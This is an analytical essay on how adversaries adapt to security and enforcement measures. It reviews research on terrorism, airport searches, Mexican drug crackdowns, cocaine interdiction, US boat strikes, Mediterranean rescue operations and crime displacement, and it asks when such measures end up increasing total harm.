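Governments in rich countries tightened security again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many people expected terrorists to turn to poorer countries. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, tested this on about 12,500 incidents from 1968 to 2003. They found no general shift of attacks from rich to poor countries, although attacks with American casualties did move to poor ones. Attacks also shifted from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially those on American targets. They conclude that homeland security has made the United States safer, but not necessarily Americans abroad.

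Displacement could explain this shift, but so could the war in Afghanistan, which gave terrorists in the region new grievances and brought Americans within reach. The data also cover little more than two years after the attacks. Enders and Sandler point out that better protection need not displace an attack, since terrorists may value a target enough to accept the greater difficulty.

*What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reviews the research that followed and finds that many counterterrorism policies have harmful side effects, either shifting attacks elsewhere or provoking a backlash.

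### Deaths and costs

Losses can change greatly even when the number of incidents stays the same, because some attacks do far more harm than others. The four hijackings of September 11 killed almost 3,000 people, as many as all transnational terrorist attacks from 1988 to 2000 combined. According to a research summary from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but greater harm to people. If ten embassy sieges with one death each gave way to six assassinations with two deaths each, incidents would fall by 40% and deaths would rise by 20%.

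Landes estimated the cost of the searches but not the harm from displaced attacks, while the research on displacement does not include the cost. The two can be combined. Let *H* be the harm from a hijacking, *K* the harm from the attack that replaces it, *s* the share of prevented hijackings that are replaced, and *C* the cost of preventing one hijacking. Searches are better than doing nothing if

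*H* − *sK* > *C*.

The table uses Landes's range for *C* and a made-up figure of $10 million in 1974 dollars for the harm done by a hijacking.

| Cost per hijacking prevented | Searches pay if the share replaced is below: replacement half as harmful | Equally harmful | Twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.24 million | always pay | 68% | 34% |
| $4.74 million | always pay | 53% | 26% |
| $9.25 million | 15% | 8% | 4% |

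If Enders is right that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, searches were worse than doing nothing unless the new attacks did much less harm. But his estimate concerns transnational terrorists, and almost none of the hijackers at American airports were terrorists. Other attacks probably replaced only a small share of their hijackings, so at the two lower costs, displacement more likely reduced the gain from searches than made them worse than doing nothing. At the highest cost, even a little displacement could make searches worse than doing nothing.

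Counting passengers' time weakens the case for searches. Landes's total cost is about 26 cents per passenger. If the delay cost each passenger another 26 cents, all three costs in the table would double, and at the highest of them the searches would be worse than doing nothing even if every hijacker they stopped had given up attacks altogether.

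## What happened after smuggling routes and streets were policed

American airports all began searching passengers on the same day, so researchers could only compare the years before with the years after. But drug enforcement and police patrols vary between towns and streets, so researchers can estimate what would have happened without them and, in some cases, trace where the adversary went.

### Crackdowns in Mexican towns

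After 2006, Mexico's federal government, then under the conservative National Action Party (PAN), spent around $9 billion a year fighting drug traffickers. Governments tend to crack down where they expect trouble, so a town with a crackdown might have had more killings anyway. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, avoids this problem by comparing towns where the PAN narrowly won mayoral elections between 2007 and 2010 with towns where it narrowly lost. PAN mayors contributed to the crackdown, and luck largely decides close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar. Dell finds no difference between them in earlier violence trends or other characteristics.

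There were 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants under PAN mayors than under mayors from other parties, or about 15 more a year in a town of 50,000. Drug-related violence rose to about 5.5 times its earlier level where the PAN narrowly won and doubled where it narrowly lost. The difference lasted for the mayor's whole term.

In over 85% of the killings, traffickers killed other traffickers. Dell's evidence suggests that the crackdowns weakened the gang that controlled a town, and that rival gangs then fought to take it over. The defender on the two routes has to predict how one adversary will react, but most of the harm in these towns came from the reaction of gangs that had not been there before.

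Dell also asks where the drugs went. In the simplest version of the model, traffickers take the shortest road from each producing area to a US border crossing or a port, avoiding towns with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. When such a mayor takes office, some predicted routes move to other towns. The table compares the same towns with and without a predicted route.

| In a given month | No predicted route | Predicted route |
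|---|---|---|
| Chance that police seize Mexican-made drugs | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Chance of a drug-related killing | 4.8% | 6.2% |

The value of the drugs seized also rose by about 18%. If this were only because police along the new routes searched harder, they should have found more cocaine too, but cocaine seizures did not change. Cocaine enters Mexico in other places and mostly travels on other roads.

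Dell roughly estimates that the crackdowns caused about 30 times as many killings in the towns where they took place as along the new smuggling routes. The estimate for the routes may be too low because the model predicts them imperfectly. The evidence for killings along the routes is also weaker. In the simplest model, the effect is no longer statistically significant when Dell leaves out towns next to those with a narrowly elected PAN mayor, but it remains significant in a version where traffickers avoid crowded border crossings.

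Nobody knows how much of the drug traffic moved and how much stopped. Dell thinks it unlikely that the crackdowns led to a large, lasting fall in drug use. If so, the government spent money on crackdowns that led to more killings, which makes this a strong candidate for a measure that was worse than doing nothing. The comparison towns were run by other parties, and the federal government may have been active there too, so the comparison measures the effect of a harder crackdown and not of the whole campaign.

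Better placement might have made the crackdowns more effective. When traffickers crowd each other at the border, making a road harder to use can lower their combined costs, as in Braess's paradox. Dell finds this for 15% of the road segments in the model. If the government could triple the cost of using 25 segments, the best choice of segments would raise the traffickers' total costs by 17%, and these would not be the 25 busiest.

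### Seizures that raise the price

A seizure can cause harm in another country even if no trafficker changes his route. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, find that violence in Mexico rose in months when seizures in Colombia made cocaine scarcer. The effect was larger near the United States and in places with several cartels.

The proposed explanation starts with cocaine users, who do not cut back much when the price rises. Dell cites an estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by about 5%. Buyers then spend 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 times as much as before, so traffickers as a group take in about 4.5% more money for 5% less cocaine. Because they cannot settle disputes over that money in court, the increase gives them more reason to fight.

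The month-to-month comparison is useful because Colombian police had no obvious reason to time their seizures to events in Mexico. But the figures for the whole period fit the explanation less well. According to Castillo and colleagues, the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 to 200 tonnes, while the American street price of a pure gram rose from about $135 in 2006 to $185 in 2009. At those prices, the smaller supply was worth about half as much as the larger one. Traffickers' total revenue would have risen only if prices in Mexico rose much more steeply or cocaine from other countries filled the gap. The evidence linking seizures to killings is therefore stronger than the evidence that higher revenue explains the link.

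Castillo and colleagues estimate that the fall in Colombian supply could explain only 10% to 14% of the rise in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009. Like the town whose guard sends attackers to its neighbour, Colombia had little reason to take even that into account, because the deaths were in Mexico.

### Cocaine routes that keep moving

*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates cocaine shipments through Central America. Each month, two trafficking organisations choose which stopping points to use, and local traffickers at those points choose where to send each shipment. Police and naval forces choose which stretches of route to watch. Whenever they catch a shipment, the traffickers raise their estimate of the risk on that stretch. If the traffickers' losses exceed what they are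 willing to bear, they open new stopping points elsewhere.

The simulation reproduced the southward spread of trafficking from Guatemala and Honduras in the early 2000s. More interdiction increased the weight of cocaine seized, but increases beyond the baseline level did not significantly change the value seized. More interdiction also did not reduce the number of active stopping points.

The weight and value of seized cocaine can diverge because cocaine becomes more expensive as it moves north. In the simulation, a kilogram is worth $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 per kilometre, so its value almost doubles over 1,000 kilometres. Traffickers can therefore accept large losses early in the journey. The simulated police also try to seize as much weight as possible, so they target large, cheap shipments. More interdiction might achieve more if they tried to destroy value instead.

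Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction is why trafficking is so widespread, but their main test doesn't establish this because it compares two ways of organising the traffickers, both with interdiction. Supporters of interdiction reply that cocaine would be cheaper without it, and Magliocca and colleagues cite research that links enforcement to higher prices than a legal market would have. Adding more interdiction can therefore be worthless even if some interdiction is better than none.

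Since September 2025, the US military has been destroying suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The strikes had killed 215 people by the end of June 2026 (Oyer, 2026, *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine, fentanyl*). The military destroyed its 70th suspected drug boat in September 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat*). In several cases, the authorities have not published detailed evidence of who the dead were.

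The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) describes an assessment by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Two months into the campaign, DEA analysts found that the strikes had disrupted smuggling routes and that cocaine prices and drug-related violence had risen. Prices later returned to their earlier level. Traffickers had moved from speedboats to larger vessels and kept close to the coast, where American forces are less likely to fire. Curaçao Chronicle's *U.S. Drug Boat Campaign Disrupts Routes but Fails to Stop Cocaine Flow* reports that they also turned to aircraft.

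Adapting to the strikes raises traffickers' costs, and a Pentagon spokesman told The Washington Post that their adaptation shows "systemic friction on their operations". But a lasting increase in their costs should have kept the price of cocaine up, and it rose only temporarily. If the strikes have not reduced the supply, they have almost no benefit, and any expense or harm, let alone 215 deaths, makes them worse than doing nothing as a way of reducing drug use.

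Oyer reports that the strikes have also made allies reluctant to share intelligence, which makes it harder to catch smugglers by other means. The DEA's assessment is limited evidence because it is internal and has no comparison group. If production rose during the campaign, for example, cocaine might have become cheaper even without the strikes.

### Rescue ships and rubber boats

Two shipwrecks near the Italian island of Lampedusa in October 2013 killed almost 400 migrants. Italy responded with Mare Nostrum, a naval operation that searched for migrant boats almost as far as Libya, and European operations followed. *Migrants at Sea* (Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2022) studies how smugglers reacted.

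Rescue operations aim to prevent drownings rather than stop smugglers, but how many people drown still depends on the choices smugglers make to earn fares. Migrants paid roughly three to four times as much for a place on a sturdy wooden boat as for one on an inflatable. Inflatables were too dangerous to attract many passengers until rescuers came close enough to pick people up.

In a made-up example, when there are no rescue ships, 1,000 people cross in wooden boats and 1% of them die. Rescue ships halve that risk and cut the risk on an inflatable boat from 20% to 3%. If nobody changed plans, deaths would fall from 10 to 5. But smugglers can now sell cheap places on inflatable boats, so 500 people cross in wooden boats and 2,000 in inflatable ones. About 62 people die, and the average passenger's risk rises from 1% to 2.5%. The direct effect of the rescue ships is 5 fewer deaths, and the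 smugglers' adaptation adds about 57.

The proof that free protection cannot hurt does not apply here because the smuggler's aims differ from the defender's. The smuggler could always have used the most dangerous boats, and avoided them only because few people would pay to board them. Rescue made every boat safer, which made even the most dangerous ones profitable.

The rescue operations covered the whole crossing at once, so Deiana and colleagues had no similar route without them for comparison and used the weather instead. Waves endanger an inflatable boat more than a wooden one. If rescue led smugglers to use more inflatable boats, the number of crossings should have become more sensitive to the waves, and it did. When all boats were inflatable and rescuers operated far out to sea, a rise of ten centimetres in wave height cut crossings by about half, in addition to its effect at other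 times.

Their estimates also show how the boats themselves changed:

| Operation | Furthest distance from the Italian coast | Cost per month | Share of crossings in inflatable boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes (2013) | 44 km | €1.5 million | 11% |
| Mare Nostrum (2013–14) | 244 km | €9.3 million | 17% |
| Triton, first phase (2014–15) | 56 km | €2.9 million | 41% |
| Triton, second phase (2015–18) | 256 km | €18.2 million | 72% |

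The third row does not fit the explanation well, because inflatable boats became much more common even though the rescuers had pulled back almost to the Italian coast. Smugglers may have needed time to switch, or they may have switched for other reasons. During the second phase, the European border agency also began destroying the boats that smugglers had used, which gave smugglers a reason to choose cheap ones.

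Another test came in the summer of 2017, when Italy introduced a code of conduct that kept private rescue ships out of Libyan waters. The share of crossings in inflatable boats fell from about 80% to 40%, and the number of crossings from Libya dropped suddenly. But the European Union banned exports of inflatable boats to Libya that July, and the Libyan coastguard was stopping a growing share of migrants by the end of the year, so the code may not fully explain these declines.

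Deiana and colleagues conclude that rescue probably increased deaths. They estimate from their model that an inflatable boat's chance of a safe passage was at most a tenth of a wooden boat's, and they expect this figure to differ greatly from what the records of crossings and deaths would suggest. About 2% of people who attempted the crossing died in its busiest years.

Deiana and colleagues stress that their findings are not an argument for ending rescue. They think migrants as a group were almost certainly better off, because many more people could afford to cross, even though the journey became more dangerous. Rescue is a reversal if the defender counts only deaths, but it may not be if she also counts the value of the crossing to the people who made it. They recommend restricting the supply of inflatable boats and opening more legal ways to migrate, both of which would reduce smugglers'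 use of dangerous boats without ending rescue.

### When crime falls nearby as well

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes more difficult, such as better locks, lighting or surveillance. They looked for displacement and for its opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also falls in places, or among kinds of crime, that the measure did not cover.

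The evaluations contain 572 tests for one or the other. Figures from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing show how often each appeared:

| What might change | Number of tests | Crime moved | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

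Across all the tests, benefits spread about as often as crime moved. Benefits spread more often in the tests that looked at nearby places, but in the other 300 tests, crime moved in 28% and benefits spread in 17%. An offender who avoids the streets around a newly protected one may still find another target or time of day.

The adaptation effect is negative when benefits spread, and the Center gives two reasons why they do. Offenders hear that a measure is in place but do not know how far it extends, so they also avoid streets where nothing has changed. They may also overestimate the extra effort that crime now takes.

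The percentages measure how often crime moved, but not how much. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall calculation, less crime moved elsewhere on average than was prevented, so the measures still reduced crime. The calculation doesn't include what the measures cost.

Evaluations can also miss displacement. Offenders may move to a district whose records the researchers do not have, or switch to crimes that victims seldom report. Even nearby, displaced crime can be spread too thinly to notice. Suppose a measure prevents ten thefts on one street, and the thieves commit ten more across 40 surrounding streets that usually have 20 thefts each. Thefts on those streets rise by about 1%, which looks like chance, even though the measure has not reduced the total number of thefts.

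### Doubled patrols in Bogotá

An experiment with enough streets can detect changes that small. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial the researchers ran with the city of Bogotá, starting in 2016. The city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither.

Random assignment makes the groups of streets alike at the start, but it does not stop crime from moving between them. Suppose two neighbouring streets have ten thefts each, and doubling patrols on one pushes two thefts onto the other. The patrolled street now has eight thefts and its neighbour has twelve. A researcher who compares them would conclude that the patrols prevented four thefts, when they prevented none. Blattman and colleagues therefore also measured crime on streets near the ones in the trial.

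Crime fell modestly on the streets with more patrols or services, though the estimates are imprecise. In most cases, it appears to have moved to neighbouring streets. Property crime moved most easily. In a 2019 version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 2% to 3% in the city's total crime. The first version, *Pushing Crime Around the Corner* (2017), found that crime rose more on other streets than it fell on the targeted ones. That would make the patrols worse than doing nothing even before counting their cost, but the later versions make more cautious claims.

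Violent crime may not have moved to other streets. The 2019 version reports a fall of about 5% in homicides and rapes across the city, but calls it only suggestive. Blattman and colleagues think that people who steal for a living have a lasting reason to find another street, while a patrol that is there at the time may prevent an attack made in anger altogether.

If the fall in violence is real, it could matter more than all the property crime that moved elsewhere. In a made-up example, a city has 100,000 property crimes a year that each do 1 unit of harm, and 1,000 homicides and rapes that each do 500. A 5% fall in the violent crimes prevents 25,000 units of harm, as much as eliminating a quarter of all property crime, but it lowers the total number of crimes by only 50 out of 101,000.

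### Which measures backfired

The table sorts these cases by what happened to the total harm, before the cost of the measure.

| Measure | Total harm | Where the adversary could turn | Harm after he switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackdowns in Mexican towns | More killings | Other roads, and towns with weakened gangs | More, because gangs fought over the towns |
| Seizures in Colombia | More killings in Mexico | No switch needed | Unchanged per gram, but more to fight over |
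| Rescue near Libya | Probably more deaths | Cheap inflatable boats | Greater for each passenger |
| Strikes on drug boats | No lasting change in cocaine supply | Larger boats, coasts, aircraft | About the same |
| Patrols in Bogotá, property crime | Little change | The next street | About the same |
| Patrols in Bogotá, homicide and rape | Perhaps 5% less | Often nowhere, if the attack was in anger | None |
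| Local measures against crime | Usually less | Familiar places and methods | Usually less than the harm prevented |

Easy switching explains why gains disappear, but not why harm rises. A thief who moves round the corner steals about as much as before, and cocaine does the same damage whether it arrives by speedboat or freighter. In the Mediterranean, however, smugglers switched to a more dangerous method, so deaths could rise even if rescue had cost nothing.

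Adversaries could see most of these measures, but they did not always know where the protection ended. Smugglers in Libya could follow the positions of Italian rescue ships on a public website, and cocaine traffickers learned that American forces seldom fired near the coast. Knowing the limits of a measure makes it easier to plan around. Offenders knew about the local measures whose benefits spread, but not which streets they covered. This matches the advantage of announcing a guard but hiding his location. The cases differ in too many other ways, however, to show how much this knowledge affected the outcomes.

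The killings in Mexico depended largely on what traffickers did to one another after the state weakened some of them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that rival dealers often keep displaced offenders off their territory, which limits how much crime moves elsewhere. The Mexican crackdowns removed that obstacle by weakening the gang in charge. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick 2020) models traffickers who either share profits peacefully or fight. In the model, seizures can increase traffickers' profits, and killing leaders makes the remaining bosses more short-sighted, so both can lead to more violence. The state in the model can reduce violence without increasing the drug supply only by concentrating on the most violent traffickers.
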